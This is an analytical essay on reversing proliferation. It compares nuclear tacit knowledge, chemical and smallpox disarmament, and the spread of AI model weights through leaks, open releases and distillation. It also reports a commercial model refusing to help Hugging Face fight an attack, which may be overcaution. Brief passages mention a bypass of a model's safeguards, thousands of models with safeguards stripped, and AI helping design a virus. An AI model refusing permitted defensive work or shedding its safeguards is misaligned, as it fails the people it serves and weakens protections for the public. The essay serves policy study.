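The uranium has also become harder to replace. In 2015 Iran could have enriched more if the agreement failed, as it later did. The 2025 strikes halted enrichment, so uranium sent abroad now might take years to make again, and Iran would lose more bargaining power by handing it over than it did in 2015. Rezaei's refusal could still be a negotiating position, since it came amid reports of contacts with Washington, which he denied. But even if Iran exports the stockpile, it will keep the engineers and knowledge that Libya never had.

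## What remains when the weapons are gone

Those who argue that proliferation cannot be undone see the knowledge Iran's engineers would keep as decisive, because no government can surrender what its scientists know. How much that matters depends on what kind of knowledge is needed to build a weapon, and on whether that knowledge survives when nobody uses it.

### Knowledge that nobody can write down

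The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people who can ride a bicycle could not explain how. Dennis gives an example from physics in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal. In the 1930s a group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, a particle accelerator it had invented, but other laboratories often failed to build one until they hired somebody who had worked on the Berkeley machines.

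In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that the physics in textbooks is permanent, short of a social catastrophe. But designing and making a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which dies with the people who have it unless they train successors. If all design and production stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, that skill might vanish. Even a state with all the old documents would then have to learn by trial and error, much as the first builders did. In this limited sense people can "uninvent" nuclear weapons, though they could still reinvent them.

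MacKenzie (1996) reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines*. The article's evidence begins with the wartime Manhattan Project, whose physicists expected the design work to be simple once they had the material. In a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi recall that one future Nobel laureate advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

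MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the American laboratories had simulation programs of up to a million lines, but the designers insisted that these did not replace judgement. They thought a prediction of a bomb's power was "pretty good" if it came within 25 percent of the measured figure. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapons design and given up. A newcomer with a good physics background took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One interviewee estimated that the whole country had about fifty good designers. The factories depended on skill too, because the written specifications had never been exact enough to guarantee that two batches would be the same.

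The designers had a motive for saying that judgement comes only from testing, because that claim was an argument against the nuclear test ban that governments were discussing. But the minority of laboratory staff who supported a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who had the most reason to defend the computer programs.

### Copying somebody else's bomb

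If documents were enough to build a bomb, a country that had them should have been able to build one much faster than the Americans did. The table uses the article's approximate dates.

| Country | Work began | First atomic test | Years taken | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
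| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | 3 |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb from a detailed description supplied by Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for Moscow. The team's leader, Yuli Khariton, first requested 70 people and was asked why he needed so many. He eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that Soviet scientists had to do all the same calculations and experiments as the Americans.

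Britain had documents and more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. These scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the work. In 1944 British planners had expected a research establishment of fewer than 400 people to cover both reactors and weapons. By 1952 more than 1,000 scientific and technical staff were working on the weapons alone, and the bomb they finished differed from the one they had meant to copy.

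Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China but still took several years to master it. An American official remarked that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Documents were not enough even inside the United States. Livermore, the country's second weapons laboratory, founded in 1952, had access to Los Alamos's written knowledge but little of its experience, and its first two tests failed.

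This record is consistent with the theory but does not prove it. Every foreign programme in the table also needed a huge industrial effort to produce its own uranium or plutonium, so the dates do not show how long the design work alone would have taken. Livermore failed partly because it chose to try something new. The first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which is hard to explain if beginners lack as much as the theory suggests. The last column shows that three of the four later countries moved from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, so tacit knowledge may matter more for a country's first bomb than for its later ones.

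### What a second builder can do without

The builders of the first bomb did not know whether it would work. Everyone now knows that a bomb can work, and that knowledge will not disappear even if the skill to build one does. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that this makes reinvention more likely, because a government will spend far more on a task it knows to be possible. Later builders also knew which approaches had succeeded and could concentrate on one.

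Machines have also replaced some of the skill. Dennis describes how PCR, a standard method of copying DNA, at first worked only for a few gifted technicians. Manufacturers then built the skill into a machine that any trained laboratory worker can use. Fast computers and precise machine tools have similarly reduced the skill needed for parts of weapons work, and people learn to handle nuclear materials in the civilian nuclear power industry.

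Buying equipment was not enough for Iraq to build a nuclear weapon. From the mid-1970s it spent heavily, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies, but it still had no bomb when war stopped the programme in 1991. Inspectors found that a lack of skilled people had hampered both uranium production and weapon design. This was not the only problem, since Israel had bombed Iraq's main reactor in 1981.

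Crude weapons are a more serious problem for the theory. Nearly all known programmes aimed at an arsenal they could improve, but a state content with simple weapons might need much less skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that nothing in their research rules this out, and that South Africa's small programme took this route to some extent.

In the 1960s, the American government tested how much beginners could do. Livermore's Nth Country Experiment gave three young physicists the task of producing a credible weapon design from public information. They had no experience of weapons and, according to the magazine Nautilus, were chosen for their ignorance of the subject. They succeeded, which showed that explicit knowledge was enough for a design. The experiment did not test whether they could have made the parts, where MacKenzie and Spinardi place much of the difficulty.

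Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably does not stop it. This seems right given the record, so the term "uninvention" overstates what would be a long delay.

### How a weapons complex comes apart

A weapons programme has to maintain more than skills. Ritchie argues that its materials, skills, institutions and meanings form a working system only while people keep linking them, and that disarmament means unmaking that system. Breaking the links is not enough, because the separate parts can remain unused until a government reconnects them.

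American nuclear testing shows how quickly the parts of a capability can decay, even when a government is trying to preserve them. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and the following year President Bill Clinton ordered the Department of Energy to stay able to test again within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada test site, held exercises and maintained a list of retired experts to call on. In 2017 the department said it would need six to ten months for a simple test and five years for one that developed a new capability.

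A 2021 study from Johns Hopkins University cast doubt on whether the United States could meet its deadlines for resuming nuclear tests. The test teams had dispersed, and much of the equipment was no longer used. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, had already said that testing would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". Veterans of testing may exaggerate how much the country has lost without them. Still, these problems arose in a rich state with thousands of warheads and a standing order to preserve the skill. A disarmed state would have less money for that purpose and less reason to spend it.

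But the United States kept its weapons after it stopped testing them. MacKenzie and Spinardi had feared an "accidental uninvention", in which designers who had never seen a test would gradually lose the ability to judge whether an ageing warhead still worked. In a 2012 study that Ritchie summarises, Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos and Christopher Henke revised this picture, describing the American response as repair. The government built expensive new research facilities, moved the laboratories from explosive tests to simulation and smaller experiments, and gave them a new purpose, "stockpile stewardship". On their account, weapons knowledge survives if somebody keeps paying to maintain it, and it can change form in the process.

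The revision weakens the idea that skill will fade by itself in a state that wants to keep it, but it weakens the case for disarmament less. A state with no warheads has no stockpile to maintain, so it would have to keep repairing its skills for the sake of a weapon it had renounced. Ritchie is therefore sceptical of claims that disarmed states could stay permanently ready to rearm.

When a weapons programme closes, its scientists are a proliferation risk because they can take their skills elsewhere. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and its partners set up science centres in Moscow and Kyiv to give former weapons scientists civilian work. The effort did not reach everyone, and Dennis points to reports that Iran later hired a former Soviet weapons scientist. The early years after a programme closes may therefore be the worst time for proliferation, even though the programme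 is also starting to lose its ability to recover.

A society can come to see a technology or practice differently without losing the knowledge behind it. An opinion piece on the website Common Dreams points out that physicists once spent years designing a spacecraft driven by nuclear explosions. Nobody has had to forget that idea, because nobody wants to build the spacecraft. Ritchie makes the same point about practices that societies now consider shameful, such as slavery and chemical warfare. Britain could return to either, but the social change required is hard to imagine.

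### Chemical weapons and common knowledge

Chemical disarmament has been possible even though the knowledge of how to make the weapons remains. Armies used poison gas on a large scale from 1915, and German chemists discovered the first nerve agents in the 1930s. The basic chemistry has been public for decades, and many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses. A country with a chemical industry already has much of the skill and equipment needed to make them.

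The eight states that declared stocks of chemical weapons, totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, have destroyed them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans the weapons for every member, with no exempt group like the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023, monitored by inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty.

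Chemical disarmament was easier than nuclear disarmament for several reasons. Gas is unreliable on a battlefield and soldiers can protect themselves against it, so generals had less to lose. The largest holders, the United States and Russia, also kept their nuclear weapons. Ageing munitions leak, which made the old stocks a burden. The stigma against chemical weapons was already strong. None of these conditions required anyone to forget how to make the weapons.

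Destroying thousands of tonnes of chemical munitions does not remove the ability to make or hide the very small amount of nerve agent an assassin needs. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2017. In March 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied it.

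### What Syria hid

Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared chemical weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, 2026). The OPCW could not confirm that the list was complete, and there was good reason to doubt it. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) notes that the government attacked civilians with sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017 and that chlorine killed people in Douma in 2018.

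Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and its successor decided to help the inspectors. By June 2026 it had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. The OPCW had to evacuate its team in March after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, but a new team arrived in May and within weeks found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites. Some of the rockets were of the type that killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

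France told the UN Security Council that the find had only begun to reveal the extent of the hidden programme, while Russia questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. Destruction began in the summer, and in August inspectors verified that Syria had destroyed 42 of the aerial bombs, the OPCW's head said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). This was the first such work in the country since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Shatta reported for the Syrian state news agency on 26 November, in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), that the country had destroyed a first chemical missile.

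Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told an interviewer that he did not believe a completely accurate declaration of the country's chemical weapons would be possible. Part of the reason is that Israel bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, to keep the weapons from extremists. Bombing may destroy weapons, but it also destroys the evidence inspectors would use to account for them. Experts quoted in Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) warned that more munitions may be buried or exposed to theft.

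Syria's disarmament failed for so long more because the government kept finished weapons and wanted to use them than because knowledge of how to make them survived. Inspectors had suspected for a decade that weapons remained, but made their breakthrough only when a new government opened the sites and files. Syrian chemists presumably know as much today as they did under Assad, but their government's aims have changed and could change again.

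### A virus made from its sequence

Until 2018, knowledge alone did not seem enough to bring smallpox back. Growing the virus took a sample, so gathering the samples into two laboratories seemed to control the whole capability. In January of that year, a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered from a company. Horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people, and the team said it wanted to develop a better vaccine, but the two viruses are similar enough for the result to imply that laboratories could remake smallpox too.

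Critics objected to the experiment and to its publication. Defenders replied that the experiment confirmed what specialists already expected. In 2015 a group of WHO advisers had concluded that, because of advances in DNA synthesis, nobody could ever completely rule out a return of smallpox. The Canadian scientists were experienced poxvirus researchers, so their success does not show that a beginner could repeat the experiment.

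The WHO's committee had delayed destroying the smallpox stocks so that the virus's complete DNA could be sequenced first. The sequence was supposed to make the samples unnecessary for research, but it also made them less necessary for anyone who wanted to recreate the virus. Anyone can copy a published sequence, and the copies cannot be collected and confined to two buildings as vials can.

The main consequence for policy was that controls have to cover the companies that make DNA. These companies can check each order and the customer's identity, and refuse suspicious requests. In 2018 such screening was largely voluntary, and a company that did not screen could charge less than those that did. WHO rules also forbid laboratories outside the two approved sites from holding more than a fifth of the smallpox genome, but enforcement depends on somebody noticing a breach. The consolidation of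 the 1970s still prevents accidents at dozens of laboratories, but it now offers less protection against a skilled group that wants the virus.

### How long a return would take

Because knowledge lasts, no reversal is permanent, but the time and money a return would take depend on which other layers are missing. Suppose a disarmed state would need six years to make new bomb material and four years to regain the skill to use it, and could do both at once. It would be six years from a weapon if it lacked both or only the material, and four years if it lacked only the skill.

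In this invented example, the loss of skill causes no extra delay unless the state already has the material. Real programmes are less simple, because making the material also takes tacit knowledge. But the example helps to explain why South Africa's retained HEU matters so much. The country already has the material, so as its former bomb-makers die, the loss of their skill becomes a larger part of what separates it from a weapon. The example also shows why MacKenzie and Spinardi worried about a black market in bomb material. A buyer would skip the longest step, making the material, and lack of skill would be the main obstacle left.

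The delay is useful only if other governments notice the attempt and act before it succeeds. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a process without stopping it. They imagine that in a world of open borders and good intelligence, outsiders would detect a state trying to reinvent the bomb. If detecting the attempt and agreeing on a response took three years, governments would have three years left to act if rebuilding took six years, but only one if it took four. Chemical weapons could return much more quickly, so the reversal has to rely more on inspections and on governments not wanting the weapons.

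### Whether AI can supply the missing skill

All these estimates assume that skill is slow to acquire. In the 1990s MacKenzie and Spinardi described tacit knowledge as a major barrier to putting human expertise into intelligent machines. But modern AI models learn from enormous amounts of text and images, including the informal advice specialists give one another when something goes wrong, so they may have absorbed some knowledge that no textbook contains.

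Most of the evidence comes from biology. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) asks about practical laboratory problems whose answers are hard to look up. Expert virologists with internet access got about 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities right. OpenAI's o3, one of the best models of the time, got about 44 percent. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper for the research organisation RAND, argues that AI companies' safety assessments had relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, since people can put much of what they call tacit into words.

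Answering a question about laboratory work is different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps people do the work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) and five in the other group (about 7 percent) completed the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

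The gap between the two results resembles the one in the Nth Country Experiment, where beginners could produce a design but nobody asked them to build it. The trial is the better evidence on tacit knowledge for the models of 2025, because it measured what people could do with their hands. It is weak evidence about the present, because the models have improved a great deal since, and a few weeks of work by beginners is a poor guide to what a trained scientist from a neighbouring field could do with the same help. The trial also had too few successes to detect a modest effect on completing the whole series.

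AI can shorten the time needed to rebuild a weapon even if it replaces only some of the tacit knowledge involved. An AI adviser that recognises a mistake early can save months of trial and error, and laboratory robots may take over some of the manual work, as PCR machines did. If such help halved the four years of learning in the earlier example, a state without bomb material would still need six years, while one that had kept its material would need two. In biology, where customers can order DNA from companies, making the necessary skills easier to acquire would leave more of the burden of preventing misuse on the companies that decide which orders to fill.

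## Why copied AI models are hard to recall

Tacit knowledge spreads slowly from person to person, but if an AI model has absorbed some of it, it can spread as fast as people can copy the model. Whether anyone can recall a dangerous capability depends on what has spread: the weights, the chips that run them, the data and methods that produce them, or outputs such as a weapon design or an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in software).

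### Copying weights, viruses and uranium

| What a holder has | Cost of another copy | Visibility | Decay | Holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Low for a laboratory able to grow it | Very low for a vial in a freezer | Slow if frozen, otherwise usually within a year | Two declared laboratories |
| HEU | High, since every kilogram needs enrichment | High for the plant, lower for a finished stock | Almost none | A few dozen states at most |
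| Weights of an open model | Almost nothing | Very low after the download | None in the file, though newer models overtake it | Unknown, probably thousands or more |
| AI chips | High, and few firms can make them | High in a large data centre, low in one machine | Wear and obsolescence within years | Many, but a few companies own much of the capacity |
| Data and training methods | Low for published work, high for practical skill | Low | Published work lasts, unused skill fades | Anyone for published methods, a few companies for the best |
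| Outputs | Almost nothing | Low until somebody uses them | An exploit fails once the flaw is gone, a design lasts | Unknown |

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes about six hours to download over a gigabit connection. Running the model is harder. A leading AI chip has roughly 200 gigabytes of fast memory, so it would take about 14 chips just to hold the weights, each costing tens of thousands of dollars. Someone who has the file but not the chips is a little like Ukraine in 1992, which held nuclear weapons it could not launch, but anyone can rent AI chips by the hour. Many other open models are small enough to run on a laptop.

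Smallpox virus is the closest comparison to model weights because both can be reproduced. But growing the virus takes living cells, trained staff and a laboratory, and the WHO was able to list 75 laboratories that had it. Most of them had no further use for their samples, whereas people download AI models to use them. A website can record how many times a model is downloaded, but not how many copies people then pass on.

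In South Africa, inspectors could test the government's declaration against the enrichment plant's uranium-235 balance. Inspectors have no equivalent balance for the files that contain a model's weights. A holder can delete a copy in front of an inspector, but this doesn't show whether other copies exist.

Chips are the layer most like uranium. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) draws on earlier work to argue that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is physical. Outsiders can find and measure it, and suppliers can refuse to sell it. However, a holder who loses most of their chips still has the model and can run it more slowly or for fewer tasks. Losing chips matters little to someone who only wants answers to a few questions about a laboratory procedure, since that takes very little computing.

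Weights also last without upkeep, unlike the Soviet warheads in Ukraine. An old model can gain abilities, because people can train it further with methods developed after its release. In early 2025, researchers taught an open model from the previous year to reason step by step by training it on only 1,000 worked examples. Newer models make older ones less attractive to most users, but a model that can help with an attack today will still be able to help with it in ten years, unless the target has changed.

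### Leaks and open releases

In February 2023 Meta offered a family of language models called LLaMA to researchers who applied for access, under a licence that barred commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Torrents let people download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Meta asked websites to take down copies and links, but the files kept circulating, and programmers soon had the smaller versions running on laptops. In July Meta released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download and use. Nobody recalled the leaked files, but they lost most of their importance once better models were freely available.

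A leak in January 2024 showed that a developer may not even try to recover a model. A customer's employee posted a model belonging to the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that the model was the company's and that the copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a file to its source. Tracing the source can deter future leaks but does not recover the copies already made.

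When capable models spread today, it is usually because their developers released them. People download them mainly from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Stan reported in August that Chinese models made up 41 percent of the site's downloads (*Hugging Face CEO*, 2026).

The best open models are now months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the leading open models' scores on a combined index of tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same level. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

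Other measures of general ability give similar results. The research group Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months in 2026, up to May. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Open models are somewhat further behind at finding and exploiting software flaws. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two leading open models and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry used different tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and put the best open model at the upper end of AISI's four-to-seven-month range.

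All these figures compare open models with closed models that the public could already use. Companies often have stronger unreleased models, so the time between when a capability first appears and when anyone can download a model that has it is probably longer. Still, a government that discovers a danger in a newly released closed model may have only a few months before an open model can do the same.

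### Distillation and rediscovery

A capability can also spread without the original file. In distillation, developers send questions to a strong model and train another model on its answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that they had generated with an OpenAI model, spending less than $600 in all. The resulting model, Alpaca, followed instructions much better than LLaMA had.

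Some later projects used even fewer examples. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes one at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

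The American government set out its objections in September in a joint advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from American models since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly got round regional restrictions by using intermediaries known as "transfer stations", and saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them across teams. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale, the evasion and the breach of the American companies' terms of use.

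American officials had already raised this complaint in July at talks in Chengdu. According to an American official cited by AsiaOne, the Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but their reply does not address the charge that companies used disguised accounts to do it.

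It is also unclear how much distillation contributed to the Chinese companies' models. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the companies' strategy. Two people familiar with the work of Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some of the dates in the agencies' advisory are hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

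The advisory also says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, a closed model made by the American company Anthropic. Judging by Raschka's figures, Fable 5 became available on about 9 June 2026. Moonshot was offering K3 online by 16 July, and Anthropic had switched Fable 5 off for nearly three weeks in between, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of ordinary access. Unless distillation works remarkably fast, the Fable 5 data probably helped only with the last stages of training. When Moonshot published K3's weights, the model was 95 days behind the closed models, so it matched a closed model from April rather than Fable 5. This fits Reuters' description of distillation as passing on selected skills but not everything a leading model can do.

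Distillation is hard to reverse because a distilled model no longer depends on its teacher. The advisory recommends that American companies watch for unusual patterns of use and subtly change the answers they give to suspected distillers. These measures may slow future distillation, but they do not affect models that have already been distilled.

Rival developers can also reach the same capability on their own. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first on Epoch AI's general index, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). These companies read the same research papers and hire one another's staff, so their discoveries are not fully independent. But no company had to steal a rival's weights to catch up, and recalling one company's model would leave the others' models in use.

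### What withdrawal can do

A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can switch it off. Anthropic did this on 12 June 2026, after the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply.

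The government lifted the order after a weeks-long dispute (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*). Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

The WHO needed years of letters and resolutions to collect smallpox virus, but a single order stopped people from using Fable 5. The order did not reduce the number of holders, because Anthropic was the only holder and kept the weights. The order also could not retrieve anything the model had already written for its users.

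Other models limited what the order could achieve. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Less than five months after the order, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index. That index measures general ability, and open models were still further behind at hacking. But by then no government could have switched off every model with that level of general ability.

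Deleting an open model from a website stops new downloads only from that site. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft released a model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it about a day later because the team had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the model, and they soon put copies back on Hugging Face. People also reposted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 after the company Runway removed it that August. Both licences allowed people to share copies, so the reposting was legal. These episodes show that a developer cannot recall a model just by deleting it, but not what would happen if sharing copies were a crime.

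Websites can also remove models uploaded by others. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that Hugging Face had taken down one model marketed for cyberattacks but still had many others without safeguards. In July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards or filters removed. This number is a poor measure of the danger, since many people want such models for harmless purposes and removing a weak model's safeguards does not make it capable, but it does indicate how much a website would have to check.

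Licences are no better at getting copies back. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. A developer can sue over a breach, but only if it can find out who broke the licence and reach them in court.

### Surviving copies and practical access

AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* warns that open-weight models can let harmful capabilities spread "rapidly and irreversibly", and notes that people can remove a released model's safeguards quickly and cheaply. Özcan and colleagues likewise write that open-weight models have "no undo button".

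Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models but wants the government to ban any model that fails a safety assessment (*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, 2026). Critics usually object that people share weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only those who obey the law. MacCarthy replies that most people get models from websites such as Hugging Face and run them on computers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. American law can reach all of these. A banned model would still exist, but few ordinary people or companies would want to deal with the underground market where they could find it.

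AISI is concerned with whether copies survive, and after a popular release some almost certainly will. But a ban could still greatly reduce how many people can use the model in practice, which is MacCarthy's concern. AISI itself says that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, and that developers can speed up its decline by offering a safer replacement.

Which measure matters more depends on the danger. If one determined group with one copy could cause a catastrophe, the surviving copies matter most. If the danger comes from many separate acts of fraud or harassment, it falls a little with each person who loses access.

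Some evidence suggests that much of the use of open models goes through hosting companies. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI handled in March for developers who build on its models. A government that could regulate a few firms of this size would affect a large share of users.

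A ban would probably work best on the largest models, because few people own enough chips to run something the size of Kimi K3. Most would need a company to rent them the hardware or run the model for them, whereas someone with a small model can run it on a laptop without that help. MacCarthy's comparison with illegal copies of films and music supports a ban only in part, because the law has made piracy less convenient for most people without making pirated files hard to find.

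Websites are already preparing for bans. Pirate Face, for example, offers open models as torrents and advertises that nobody can ever take them down. This is an overstatement, because a torrent works only as long as somebody keeps sharing the file, and people may lose interest in an old model that takes up terabytes. But plenty of people would probably volunteer to share a dangerous model that a government had just banned.

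A ban may also mostly drive away users who meant no harm. In a hypothetical example, a model has 100,000 users, of whom 100 intend serious harm, and a ban drives away 99 percent of the others but only 30 percent of those 100. The total number of users falls by almost 99 percent, but 70 of the people who intend harm remain. The ban would stop more of them if most were impulsive or unskilled people who relied on a convenient website.

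Losing access can hurt defenders as well. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company fought the attack with GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). If criminals alone had been willing to use such a model, Hugging Face would have had one fewer tool. MacCarthy's proposal would cause this problem only if GLM 5.2 failed its assessment, but it could fail, because a model that is good at investigating attacks may well also be good at carrying them out.

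An American ban would not reach people who use foreign websites and data centres, as MacCarthy acknowledges. Nobody knows how well it would work even inside the United States, because the government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla.

### Making a spread output harmless

Some AI outputs can lose their effect even if every copy survives. For example, a software exploit stops working on any computer whose owner has patched the flaw it targets.

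The best-known example is a software leak that predates today's AI models. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Nobody could recall the tool, but Microsoft had released a fix a month before the leak that protected the computers that had installed it. In May, a self-spreading program called WannaCry used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers whose owners had not installed the fix. Copies of EternalBlue are still easy to find, but they are of little use against an up-to-date machine.

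The lag between closed and open models matters for this kind of defence because it gives software makers time to repair any flaws that developers find first with closed models. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare as the lag shrinks. If finding and repairing a flaw took two months and most users took another three to install the repair, a lag of seven months would be long enough but a lag of four would not. Some equipment, such as old industrial machinery and medical devices, may never receive a repair.

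Repairing a flaw also doesn't stop people from using the model that found it to look for others. Defenders can run the same model on their own software and repair the flaws it finds, so they may gain as much from its spread as attackers do. But they have to repair every serious flaw, because an attacker can exploit any they miss.

This kind of repair depends on somebody controlling the target, as Microsoft controls Windows. Nobody controls the human immune system that way, so if an AI model helped to design a dangerous virus, the nearest equivalent would be a vaccine, which takes months or years to develop and has to be given to people one at a time. There is no such repair for a nuclear weapon design, and the main protection is still that few people can get the uranium or plutonium to build a weapon.

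## Proposals for gathering AI capabilities back into fewer hands

Nobody can reliably recall copies of a model's weights, so most proposals for reversing AI proliferation rely on other measures. Governments could collect the chips that train and run models, make hosting companies refuse dangerous models, offer holders of such models access to a strong model in exchange for their own, or punish holders who refuse to give theirs up. If these measures fail, governments can still build defences.

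### Gathering chips into monitored sites

The most detailed plan for consolidation comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless developers first learn to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with commentary. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades.

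The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations and requires American and Chinese inspectors to approve runs of between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24, so leading developers had already passed the upper limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them set a limit on training, and MIRI's limit is the lowest. MIRI's proposal is also the only one of the eight that would gather existing chips into monitored sites.

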